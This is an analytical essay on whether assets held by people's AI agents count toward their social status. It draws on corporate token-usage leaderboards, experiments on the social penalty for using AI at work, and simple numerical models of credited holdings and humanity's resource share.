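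Suppose that AI makes food, clothes and films free for everybody in Ines's town. Her AI also holds two miles of lake shore for her, a large data centre and a contract for the electricity to run it. Ruth's AI holds nothing. The two women eat and dress alike, but Ruth's AI can't make her another lake shore. If the neighbours know that the shore is held for Ines, it still marks her rank even though other goods are free.

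Alfano and Maffettone's argument does not rule this out. A Van Gogh, their example of a scarce good, is no less scarce when an AI bids for it at auction. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas credits the writer Séb Krier with the similar point that the original *Mona Lisa* would not sell for less just because AI could make a flawless copy.

Holdings like these could also buy human time. A waiter who can get any dinner for free has no reason to work for dinners, but might well work for a cottage on the lake. Ines could then use what her AI holds to fill her house with human servants, while Ruth could offer servants only hours of her own time in return for theirs. So even if human service became the main mark of rank, AI-held resources could still determine who had it. The servants would also be a visible sign of those resources to everyone who came to dinner, whereas few people would ever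 see the electricity contract.

Fortune (2026) describes scarcity moving in both of these directions, down to AI's physical inputs and up to live events that AI cannot reproduce. Its main evidence for live events is that a record 159 million people went to Live Nation shows in 2025. That figure suggests that people like concerts, but it doesn't measure how many went to impress their friends.

The argument from dependants therefore works best for scarce resources that people can see or can infer from the AI's spending. It works badly for free output and for the AI's own idleness, no matter how many copies of the AI someone has.

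### Having an AI and having what it holds

Ines might gain status just by having a remarkable AI, as people once did by owning the only car in the village. Some people already compete over how much they use AI, in rankings that count the tokens (small chunks of text) a model processes for them. This kind of status depends on other people having less or worse AI, so it would fade as the technology spread, much as the machine would stop being special between phase 1 and phase 2.

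The status people gain from what their AI holds need not fade when others get the same model. If Ruth and Ines have the same model, neither can boast about the model itself, but Ines's still holds $50 million for her, while Ruth's holds $500. If Ruth instead had a far better model that hardly anyone else could use, but still only $500, her neighbours might envy her as they would someone with a brilliant butler and no money.

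In Veblen's time that butler would soon have left, because keeping servants took a steady supply of money. A houseful of servants was therefore good evidence of wealth. An AI that costs 20 dollars a month is not, so neighbours who want to know how rich Ines is will have to find out what the AI holds.

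## Evidence from people who use AI today

For a few months in 2026, employees at several technology companies could see how much AI their colleagues used. Some competed to use the most, which suggests that people can gain status from the AI resources they command. But in most experiments on the subject, observers thought less of workers who used AI. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments were mostly about skill and effort, while the company rankings were partly about resources.

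### Competing over tokens

The rankings counted tokens, which are chunks of text about four characters long, or three quarters of a word. A prompt of one or two sentences takes around 30. AI companies generally charge by the token, so an AI agent that works nonstop for hours can run up a large bill.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user averaged 281 billion, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

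Some of this use served only to raise the total. Employees left agents running for hours, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Meta engineers told Gergely, in the software industry newsletter *The Pulse*, that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, as any colleague could see from their prompts. A Microsoft engineer admitted to asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, and to having it build prototypes only to throw them away. Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching the counts anyway, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

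Not all of these people were showing off. The Microsoft engineer was fairly new there and worried about appearing to use too little AI. At Salesforce, where anyone could look up a colleague's spending, many developers aimed to spend slightly more than average, which looks more like caution than boasting.

Claudeonomics closed two days after The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on it. According to a notice on the page, it closed because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said management had not asked the employee to take it down, but Gergely suspects the company had noticed the waste.

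ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes how the fashion was fading everywhere by late July because of the cost. A Bain consultant said that token costs at her firm's big clients had doubled almost every other month. In the spring, executives had promoted heavy use as a sign of a top performer, but by summer it could just as easily be a sign of someone wasting the company's money. Shopify has renamed its 2025 leaderboard, the earliest Gergely knows of, a "usage dashboard" so that people won't compete to top it.

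The rankings do show that people will credit a person with what that person's AI uses. Employees received titles such as "Token Legend" for tokens their agents consumed, and nobody seems to have proposed giving the titles to Claude instead. The Information called the practice "conspicuous consumption", Veblen's term for spending that is meant to impress.

These rankings are poor evidence about wealth, though. The tokens belonged to the employer, so a high total was more like a large expense account than a fortune. Tokens are also gone once an agent has used them, whereas Ines's fund is still there the next day. People may have climbed the rankings for money or job security, since Meta had told its staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and had introduced very large bonuses for its highest performers. Nor did a high rank amount to high standing in the company, as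 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was not in the top 250.

### The penalty for using AI

A year before Claudeonomics became news, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reported four experiments with 4,439 people in total. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

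In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

Their fears were justified. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. This held across 384 descriptions that varied the employees' age, gender and occupation.

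The researchers then had 801 people do a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers knew that their pay depended on how well the candidate performed, which gave them a reason to judge carefully. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the non-user, while frequent users were more likely to choose the daily user.

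Finally, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to see AI users as lazy and therefore as a poor fit, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, which clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and participants thought AI users were a slightly better fit.

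*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier poster on the first three experiments, offers an explanation. AI reduces the effort and ability that a task requires, so observers can't tell how much of either an AI user has, and they assume the worst. But Reif told Dolan that the evaluators were judging a stranger, and that someone with a long reputation for hard work might not suffer as much.

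Observers also penalise AI users when they can see that the work is just as good. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer. Reviewers who were told that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

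The penalty can extend to pay. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people decided what to offer a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average, but $33 if the designer was going to use AI. The researchers also found that people cut real payments to gig workers who had used AI. Two of their studies traced the lower pay to a belief that AI users deserved less credit for the result.

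Researchers mostly found the same penalty again in 2026, but they also learned more about when it goes away. That spring, the software company Atlassian had 961 American office workers rate an imaginary colleague based on an email summarising a business proposal. Those who learned that AI had helped were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. But in workplaces that celebrated AI use, the impression that AI users were lazy almost vanished.

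Experiments led by Samuel Meyers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem support the same conclusion. Supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) reports that employees had a 68% chance of being trusted if they had not used AI and a 24% chance if they had. Tangermann writes that AI users lost trust even where employers encouraged AI. But Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site *Hayadan*, reports that the penalty persisted where the employer merely allowed AI, while explicit encouragement weakened it enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

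The clearest reversal comes from recruitment. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with hiring experience to compare pairs of invented CVs. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was weaker for graphic designers and stronger among recruiters who often used AI.

However, a CV that lists AI skills describes an ability, whereas the engineers who reviewed the Python code thought AI had done some of the work. An employer can want someone who is good with AI and still give them less credit for each thing they make with it.

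How people judge AI use also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people judged others harshly for using AI to write personal messages, but much less harshly for using it to write code or organise schedules.

Workplace culture therefore explains some of the contrast with the leaderboards. Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were encouraging their staff to use AI, and researchers would expect the penalty to be smallest at such companies. But culture alone doesn't explain why using more AI than anyone else would count as an achievement.

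### When the work feels like one's own

In August 2026, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked AI users to describe one recent task they had done with AI whose result felt like theirs, and another whose result did not (*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 2026). Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, social media and universities. Most participants were white, well educated and heavy users of AI, so the survey is a better source of ideas than of percentages.

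People felt the work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten its output, but they disowned work they had merely approved. One respondent had reviewed the output and been "in the loop" but had not felt in charge.

People were less sure they could have done a task without AI when the result felt like their own work. For these tasks, 42% said they definitely could have, compared with 63% for tasks whose results did not feel like their own. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw, and they used AI to make the illustrations they had imagined. Another compared using AI to directing a human paralegal. The tasks that did not feel like people's own work were more often routine emails and formatting, which they could have done themselves but didn't care about.

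People also disowned things they did not understand. One respondent had produced software with AI but could not follow most of the code and did not feel responsible for it. Similarly, Ines might not feel that a fund she has never looked at is hers, even though the neighbours envy her for it.

An experiment described in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) supports the main finding. About 270 professionals did writing tasks with and without AI. When they copied and pasted what the AI wrote, their sense of ownership fell by nearly 20%. When they used AI to develop their own ideas, it stayed close to its level without AI.

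Outside observers seem to apply a similar test. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger version of the team's pay research, found that people paid AI users less because they saw them as showing less effort and less agency. Agency here means being the source of the main idea or creative contribution. Workers who kept that role recovered most of the lost pay.

Getting credit for work done with AI may become harder as AI improves. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI. Some participants judged how they would see themselves in the team, and others how they would see a colleague. In general, they felt that the human owned the work less when the AI was more competent or took more initiative. This is weak evidence, because there were only 50 participants and the meetings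 were imaginary, but it fits the idea that someone whose AI does nearly everything gets little credit for the result.

### Credit for skill and credit for command

Two kinds of credit are involved here. Credit for skill recognizes someone's ability and effort, and a brilliant chess player can get it without having any money. Credit for command recognizes that someone has resources to use for their own ends, however they acquired them, so a lottery winner gets it without getting credit for skill. Hired managers get little credit for command, because they direct money for the shareholders' benefit.

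Most of the experiments measured credit for skill. Participants judged whether a worker seemed competent or lazy, or how much pay the work deserved. The leaderboards came closer to measuring command over resources, because they counted the tokens each person's agents had used rather than the person's own work. But they measured this imperfectly, since the employer owned the tokens and executives took heavy use as a sign of productivity.

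The would-be illustrators fall somewhere in between. They could not claim to have drawn the pictures, but deciding what the pictures should show was enough to make the books feel like theirs. People who commission a house from an architect often feel much the same way.

This is why Ines's neighbours could credit the AI with picking the investments and still count the whole fund as hers. The 9% penalty for AI-assisted code doesn't imply that observers would count only 91% of an AI-managed fortune.

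Respondents in the ownership survey were sometimes proud of their work but reluctant to mention AI, because they feared others would think they had done nothing. Hiding the AI protects a writer's credit for skill, but if Ines hides the fund that her AI manages, she loses her credit for command.

An experiment with money shows that the two can still affect each other. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count particular emojis in five crowded grids. Some could press a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always correct. Later, 491 other people in the UK learned how often each worker had used the button and could spend up to 40 pence of their own to destroy some or all of the worker's £1 bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and they gained nothing by it. They made these choices only about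 workers who had earned the full bonus by answering every question correctly.

On average, participants destroyed about 10% of a worker's bonus when the worker had no access to AI, and 36% when the worker had used it on all five grids. The amount rose steadily with each use. Participants destroyed slightly more when a worker claimed not to have used AI than when they could see that the worker hadn't, presumably because they did not fully believe the claim. Participants who regularly used AI themselves increased the punishment less as the worker's use rose.

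Under the experiment's rules, the money belonged to the worker, so participants had no reason to think it belonged to the AI. Many of them accepted that the worker had the pound and destroyed some of it because they thought it undeserved. Participants also rated heavier AI users as lazier and less competent, and those who gave harsher ratings tended to destroy more of the money.

Ines's neighbours might similarly agree that she is rich but resent her for it, and so deny her some of the good treatment that status usually brings. But people may not expect an investor to work for her returns the way they expect a paid worker to earn a bonus. They already tolerate a lot of inherited money, and someone who resents the fortune Ines's AI made might have resented an inheritance just as much.

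### An experiment on what an AI holds

None of these studies measures the standing that people gain from assets an AI holds. An experiment that did so could be fairly simple. Researchers would ask people to place the residents of an imaginary town on a ladder from 1 to 10, according to their standing there. The residents would have the same job, salary and house, and the descriptions would differ only in what they said about another $10 million:

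- The resident owns and manages the money herself.
- A human adviser manages it in an account in her name.
- An AI manages it in an account in her name.
- An AI keeps it in a separate company and uses it as she would want.
- An AI in the town holds it for nobody in particular.
- There is no such money.

Status depends on what other people think, so the researchers could pay participants for correctly guessing where most others would rank a resident, as well as asking for their own opinion. They should also ask separately how rich, how skilled and how deserving she seems. Otherwise they might mistake the usual lower opinion of people who use AI for a refusal to count the money as hers.

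To estimate the credit weight, some participants would see residents who own and manage smaller sums themselves. If $10 million managed by an AI puts a resident on the same rung as $6 million she manages herself, the credit weight is 0.6. If $10 million managed by the human adviser also counts for only $6 million, people are discounting any money that someone else manages, and the discount is not specific to AI.

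Further versions could vary one feature at a time, such as whether the resident can withdraw the money, whether she knows how much there is, or whether the neighbours have seen her spend any. If being able to withdraw the money made a large difference even when she never did, control would matter more than the examples of blind trusts and hired managers suggest.

Answers about an imaginary town might not match how people treat those they know. A follow-up could use real groups of colleagues and real money, with AI agents acting for each person as they did in Anthropic's Project Deal. The researchers would give the agents different sums at random, tell everyone who had what, and let the group choose someone to chair its meetings or to decide how to spend a shared budget. Because skill would play no part in who got more money, a preference for the people whose agents held the most would be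 evidence that AI-held assets give people standing.

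## Whether the split between humans and AI drops out of status comparisons

Nobody has run that experiment, but a numerical example shows how much its result would matter. In a hypothetical world with two people, Ann and Ben, and 1,000 units of resources, each person holds 10 units directly. Ann's AI holds 290 for her, and Ben's AI holds 90 for him. The other 600 are held by independent AIs, which serve neither of them.

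Let *h* be what a person holds directly, *a* what an AI holds for that person, and *w* the credit weight. Other people then treat the person as having this many units, which are the person's credited holdings:

*h* + *w* × *a*

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that everyone knows who holds what, but Ines's neighbours might not.

| Credit weight | Ann's credited holdings | Ben's credited holdings | Ratio | Difference | Human share |
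|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 155 | 55 | 2.8 to 1 | 100 | 21% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 | 200 | 40% |

Ownership is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how other people count what AI holds. If they ignore it, Ann and Ben count as equals and humanity is credited with 2% of the world's resources. If they give full credit for it, Ann counts as three times as rich as Ben and humanity is credited with 40%.

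Giving AI-held resources a weight of only 0.1 puts Ann at 39 units and Ben at 19, a ratio of about two to one. Because their direct holdings are equal, any weight above 0 puts Ann ahead, so someone who cares only about rank doesn't need to know whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.9.

This changes if observers give Ann and Ben different weights. Suppose Ann's AI keeps her 290 units in an obscure company and observers give those units a weight of 0.2, while Ben's AI uses an account in his name and he gets full credit. Ann is then credited with 68 units to Ben's 100. She needs a weight above about 0.31 to stay ahead of him.

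### How much rank matters

A person's status could depend on whether they have more than others, how many times more, or how many units more. Research on income gives some idea of which of these people care about. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) analysed surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. They scored each person by the fraction of other people in their country who earned less, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest.

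They then compared this score with others that take account of the size of the gaps. If richer and poorer people count equally, their general formula simplifies to

*R* = *L* / (*L* + *U*)

*L* is the sum of the gaps between a person's income and each lower income, with each gap raised to the power *γ* before adding. *U* is the same sum for higher incomes. When *γ* is 0, every gap counts as 1 and only rank matters. When *γ* is above 0, someone far richer counts for more than someone slightly richer.

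A model based only on rank fit the data best in 79 of 88 countries in the latest survey. Under this model, someone who earns $20,000 is bothered as much by two people who earn $30,000 and $40,000 as by two who earn $40,000 and $50,000.

These results rely on self-reported household incomes and can't show that a low rank makes people unhappy. Rank also stopped predicting well-being when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size. They think this is because people compare the figures they can see and talk about.

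In *Income Status and Life Satisfaction*, FitzRoy and Nolan (2021) doubt that rank is all that matters. They followed 27,262 people in the UK over two decades and compared each with others of similar age, sex, education and region. Rank, a person's own income and the group's average income all usually helped predict life satisfaction. They add that if only rank mattered, the poorest households would gain nothing from extra money that left everyone in the same order, which they find implausible.

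People under 45 tended to be more satisfied when their comparison group earned more. Economists call this the tunnel effect, after drivers stuck in a tunnel who cheer up when the next lane starts to move. Similarly, a young Ben might be pleased that Ann's AI is doing well if he expects his own to do as well soon.

### Moving wealth between people and their AIs

At a credit weight of 1, credited holdings equal *h* + *a*. If Ann hands her last 10 units to her AI, *h* falls by 10, *a* rises by 10, and her credited total stays at 300. If Ben does the same, the share that humans hold directly falls from 2% to zero, but Ann still has three times as much as Ben, a lead of 200 units. If they instead took everything back and managed it themselves, the direct share would rise to 40% without changing anybody's standing.

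If people get full credit for the resources their AIs hold, the split of resources between people and their own AIs has no effect on status comparisons, whether people care about rank, ratios or differences.

If holdings handed to an AI count at a weight *w* below 1, a person who hands over *x* units loses (1 − *w*) × *x* in credited holdings. At a weight of 0.5, Ann would go from 155 credited units to 150 by handing over the last 10 units she holds herself, and Ben would go from 55 to 100 by taking back the 90 his AI holds. At a weight of 0.2, Ben could overtake Ann by taking back his 90, with 100 credited units to her 68, though he owns a third as much as she does.

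A low credit weight, meaning that resources held by an AI add little to the status of the person it serves, would give people who care about status a reason to manage their own money even if an AI would do it better. People who don't care about status would be much less affected.

There is one case in which the split cancels out even at a low weight. Suppose everyone has the same proportion *p* of their wealth in AI hands. A person with total wealth *W* then has credited holdings of

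*W* × (1 − *p* + *w* × *p*)

The part in brackets is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we divide one person's holdings by another's. Ben holds 90% of his wealth through his AI. If Ann did too, she would hold 30 units directly and 270 through her AI. At a weight of 0.5, she would have 165 credited units to Ben's 55, and at a weight of 0, she would have 30 to his 10. Both ratios are three to one, as with full credit.

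In the original example, the ratio falls to 2.8 at a weight of 0.5 because AI holds about 97% of Ann's wealth, so she loses a slightly larger share than Ben does. The cancelling also works only for ratios and rank. If AI held 90% of each person's wealth, the difference between them would be 200 units at full credit, 110 at a weight of 0.5 and 20 at a weight of 0.

### When independent AI holdings matter

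The 600 independent units don't affect any of these comparisons. If they grew to 6 million, Ann would still have three times as much as Ben. They affect standing only if people compare themselves with AI systems too.

People can leave AI out of status comparisons even when it is far better than they are. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, but the world champion is still famous for beating other people.

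If people do include AI, a lot depends on how many AIs they count. Take full credit, so that Ann has 300 units and Ben has 100:

- If one AI holds all 600 independent units, it comes first, Ann second and Ben third.
- If six AIs hold 100 each, Ann comes first and Ben ties with all six.
- If 600 AIs hold one unit each, Ann comes first and Ben second.

The human share is 40% in every case. In the last case, Ben's score rises on the measure that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used. He scores 0 when compared with Ann alone, because he is ahead of nobody. He scores 0.998 when the ranking includes the 600 poor AIs, because he is then ahead of 600 of the 601 others.

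The two agents that traded ping-pong balls at Anthropic were both copies of Claude. People could reasonably count them as one AI or two, and it is hard to say which is right.

The size of an AI's fortune may matter less than people expect. Suppose a single AI holds the 600 units. If only rank counts, Ann is ahead of one rival and behind another, so her score is 0.5 however rich the AI becomes. If gaps matter in proportion to their size (*γ* = 1), she is 200 ahead of Ben and 300 behind the AI, so her score is 200/500, or 0.4. If the AI's holdings then grow to 6,000, her score falls to about 0.03. The income surveys fit the rank version better, in which she loses only one place, but they compared people with others in the same country, none of whom had as much as a whole economy of machines might.

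### An AI that serves everyone

Suppose that 400 of the 600 independent units come to serve Ann and Ben equally, and that observers credit Ann and Ben with 200 each. Ann now has 500 units and Ben has 300. The ratio between them falls from 3:1 to 5:3, but Ann still leads by 200 units. The human share doubles from 40% to 80%.

Whether Ben's standing has improved depends on what kind of inequality people care about. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* describes the two usual kinds: relative inequality, which doesn't change when all incomes grow by the same percentage, and absolute inequality, which doesn't change when they all grow by the same amount. Most researchers use relative inequality, and by that measure Ben has caught up somewhat.

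Ordinary people often seem to judge inequality by ratios rather than differences. Developing Economics' *Unequal Inequalities Revisited* (2017) gives an example from the economist S. Subramanian: most people would not see $0 against $1 million and $1 million against $2 million as equally unequal, though the gap is the same. But *Income Transformation and Income Inequality* (1997), a questionnaire study, found that the kind of inequality people had in mind depended on how high the incomes were. People who think in ratios when incomes are low might think in differences when incomes are higher.

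Even when status is measured by ratios, Ben's standing rises only if Ann's falls, as with Ruth and the dentist. If the AI instead divided the 400 units in proportion to what they already had, Ann would have 600 and Ben 200. The ratio would stay at three to one, and the difference would double to 400. No way of dividing the units improves both people's standing relative to each other, though both could buy more.

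This assumes that people credit Ann and Ben with their shares of the common fund. If people think of it as the AI's money, or nobody's, nothing changes except what Ann and Ben can spend.

### Which premise of the positional argument fails

According to the positional argument, humanity should keep its share of the world's resources because people value their relative standing and resources held by AI lower the standing of humans. Whether AI holdings lower human standing depends on how much credit principals get for them and whether people compare themselves with AI.

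| | People compare themselves only with people | People also compare themselves with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | AI holdings rank people against each other but can't lower everyone | Only the 600 independent units can lower human standing |
| No credit | AI holdings don't affect anyone's standing | All 980 AI-held units can lower human standing |

If people compare themselves only with people, the claim fails at any credit weight. Ann's 290 units may lower Ben's status, but they raise hers by the same amount. AI holdings can't lower everyone's status in a ranking of humans, just as growth can't raise everyone's. Total status is the same whether humans hold 2% or 40% of the world's resources.

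If people also compare themselves with AI and principals get full credit for proxy holdings, the claim is true of independent AI holdings and false of proxy holdings. The share that matters is then 40%, and it would not matter if the 2% fell to zero. Christiano counts the same way when he puts aligned AI's money on the human side. Only someone who sees AI as a competitor and gives principals no credit has reason to worry about the 2%.

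With partial credit at a weight of 0.5, observers credit people with 210 units. They may credit the other 190 to the AIs or to nobody.

Even if AI holdings do lower human standing, it doesn't follow that humanity should keep a constant share of resources. Suppose Ann has 300 units, Ben has 100 and one AI has 600, and then all their holdings grow tenfold. Humanity still has 40% of the total, and Ann is still second with half as much as the AI, but she is now 3,000 units behind it instead of 300. If she cares about the absolute gap, keeping humanity's share constant has not protected her.

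Now suppose the human share halves during the same growth, which leaves Ann with 1,500 units, Ben with 500 and the AI with 8,000. Ann is still second, and she is five times richer than before. If she cares only about rank, the halving has not made her worse off. She has reason to object when the AI overtakes her at 300 units, but not to what happens afterwards.

So the conclusion follows only for people who compare their own holdings with AI's as a ratio and want to keep that ratio steady. That may describe many people, since ratios come naturally to anyone who thinks about shares of a total. But the conclusion requires considerably more than that people care about status.

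How much people care about their standing also varies between countries. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and life evaluation was about 80% smaller in countries with the most volunteering and helping than in those with the least. The link was three times as large in the most materialistic countries as in the least materialistic.

Writers disagree about how abundance would affect competition for status. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI could make cooperation more attractive than conflict, accepts that concern for status can set people against each other but expects a vast increase in resources to soften this somewhat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to turn to status once their other needs are met. Both could be right if people in a very rich world competed harder for rank but had less to lose by coming last.

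### Counting the same holdings twice

One reply is that many people do see AI as a rival, and there is some evidence for this in comparisons of ability. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Students who more often compared their abilities with AI's were more anxious that AI would replace them, but also more motivated to learn to use it. The paper cites seven earlier studies in which employees' comparisons of themselves with robots helped explain why humanlike robots made them feel less secure in their jobs.

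Students who worry that AI writes better than they do may not care how much money it has. Most would probably find it strange to compare their wealth with an AI's, but the comparison might seem more natural if AI systems came to own famous buildings and outbid people for houses.

*The Comparative Trap* (2026) argues, from earlier research, that users tend to see what they can do with AI as part of their own ability, and so come to compare one person plus AI with another person plus AI. On that view, Ben compares himself and his AI with Ann and hers, and neither AI is ranked separately.

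*Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) measured how much people include AI in their sense of self. Participants chose pictures of circles, representing the self and AI, that best showed how much the two overlapped, how far apart they were, how central AI was and how large it was. In a sample of 240 Chinese students and employees, those who had included AI more felt less threatened by it 15 days later.

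Participants who saw working with AI as part of their identity also felt less threatened, but only if they scored fairly high on the circles. The researchers measured threat only once, so people who already felt safe may have been more willing to see AI as close to themselves. The study also concerned people's own AI, and Ben may feel that his AI is part of him but still see Ann's as a threat.

An AI can therefore be a rival to some people and an extension of the self to others. The trouble comes when someone puts it in both places in one ranking. Suppose Ben credits Ann with all 300 of her units, and then lists her AI separately with the 290 it holds. He does the same for himself:

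| | Each unit counted once, full credit | AI-held units counted twice | Each unit counted once, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Ann | 300 | 300 | 155 |
| Ann's AI | 0 | 290 | 145 |
| Ben | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Ben's AI | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,380 | 1,000 |

The middle column can't be right, because the world contains only 1,000 units. The column counts the 290 and the 90 twice, and the same money puts Ben behind Ann and then behind her AI. This is like counting a bakery twice in a town's wealth, once as the company's and again as its owner's.

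Let *v* be the fraction of an AI's holdings that observers credit to the AI itself. To avoid double counting, *w* + *v* can't be more than 1. If Ann gets full credit, her AI gets none and drops out of the wealth ranking. If she gets half, her AI can get up to the other half, as in the last column. Ben is then behind both of them, even though no money is counted twice.

It is easy to make the same mistake in the positional argument. Someone who says that AI has made Ann rich, and also that humans have lost standing because AI holds 98% of everything, counts her 290 units twice, once as hers and once as a competitor's. With this double counting, a human share of 40% and an AI share of 98% add up to 138%.

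Ben can still envy Ann for her money and envy her AI for its skill at investing. That isn't double counting, because skill isn't counted in the 1,000 units. Ann and Ben may also disagree about whose money the AI holds. Each person's ranking would be consistent, but a pollster who averaged their answers could easily get a total above 1,000 units.

### Humanity's standing as a group

Another reply is that some people care how humanity as a whole compares with AI, separately from how they rank among other people. They might be proud of humanity's wealth the way Norwegians may be proud of their oil fund.

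People may easily come to think this way. In minimal group experiments, people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *A moral Turing test*, a study of how people judge moral opinions written by AI, suggests that sorting authors into "human" and "AI" may be enough to make people favour the human side. But favouring a human's opinion is very different from minding that AI has a larger share of the world's resources.

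Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues offer another reason to expect such feelings. They suggest that in close-knit societies, the standing of people's groups can matter more than their own standing within a group. If so, a society could put less weight on individual rank and more on humanity's rank.

For people who feel this way, the human share matters directly. With full credit, humanity has 400 units and independent AI has 600, so humanity ranks second of the two groups. Counting AI as a single group avoids the question of how many AIs there are. But the human share still includes proxy holdings, so when Ann hands her last 10 units to her AI, humanity still has 400 and people who care about its rank have no reason to object.

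If people got no credit for what their AIs hold, humanity would have 20 units and AI would have 980. So two people who care equally about humanity's standing could look at the same world and disagree about whether humanity is close behind AI or very far behind.

Some writers object to treating AI as the other side. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson compares treating it that way to keeping everyone on Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. He accepts that once both groups exist, it might make sense to support one's own. But before anyone lives in space, both groups are only possible descendants, and he thinks the same is true of future humans and future AIs.

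If people came to see AIs as humanity's children, they might take pride in the 600 independent units, as parents do in a rich child. Humanity would then gain standing from AI that served no human. Hanson's argument gives people a reason to feel this pride, but can't show that they would. It would also be harder to feel than a parent's pride, because parents usually hear from their children, and an independent unit might be a fund that invests in other funds.

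Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* and would bring even unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control over the future. Barnett sees no impartial moral reason to put human values ahead of AI values. Someone who agreed might accept that people mind being overtaken by AI but give this little weight, as we do a family's wish to remain the richest in town.

Legal rights would also make it clearer which resources an AI holds independently. If an AI could own a house, its neighbours would have less reason to attribute the house to a principal, and more reason to compare it with their own.

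Pride in humanity would not resolve the status comparison between Ann and Ben. When the AI that serves everyone takes control of 400 of the independent units, humanity moves from second place to first, with 800 units to AI's 200. Ben can be proud of that and still mind that Ann has 500 of the 800.

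## How AI holdings change standing between people

When people compare themselves only with one another, as Ann and Ben do, the total that AI holds can't lower everyone's standing. It matters much more whose AI holds it. Ruth may lose standing to Ines if Ines's AI keeps outcompeting hers, or if AI-managed money grows fastest for people who already have the most.

### Contests between agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines gaps in power and prosperity that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in how good the agents are and how many each person has.

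Even when an agent is on the market, people need the money to pay for it, a version that works in their language, and some idea of how to use it. Someone can chat with an excellent model and still lack a working agent, because an agent also needs software around the model and connections to banks, shops and other services.

An agent's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools and databases it can use, and how it tends to behave. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can give advice but can't act on it. The best behaviour depends on the job. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

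More agents help because they can try several approaches to a problem at once. In research Sharp and colleagues cite, the gains were larger on harder tasks but could shrink quickly when the agents were very similar. A varied team of weaker agents sometimes beat a single stronger one. So a rich person who runs a thousand copies of one agent probably gets much less than a thousand times the benefit.

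Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier gaps in access to computers or the internet. A person with many agents has something more like a staff than a better tool, and the agents deal directly with one another. If Ines and Ruth both want the same cottage, who gets it may depend on whose AI bids more cleverly rather than on their own nerve or charm.

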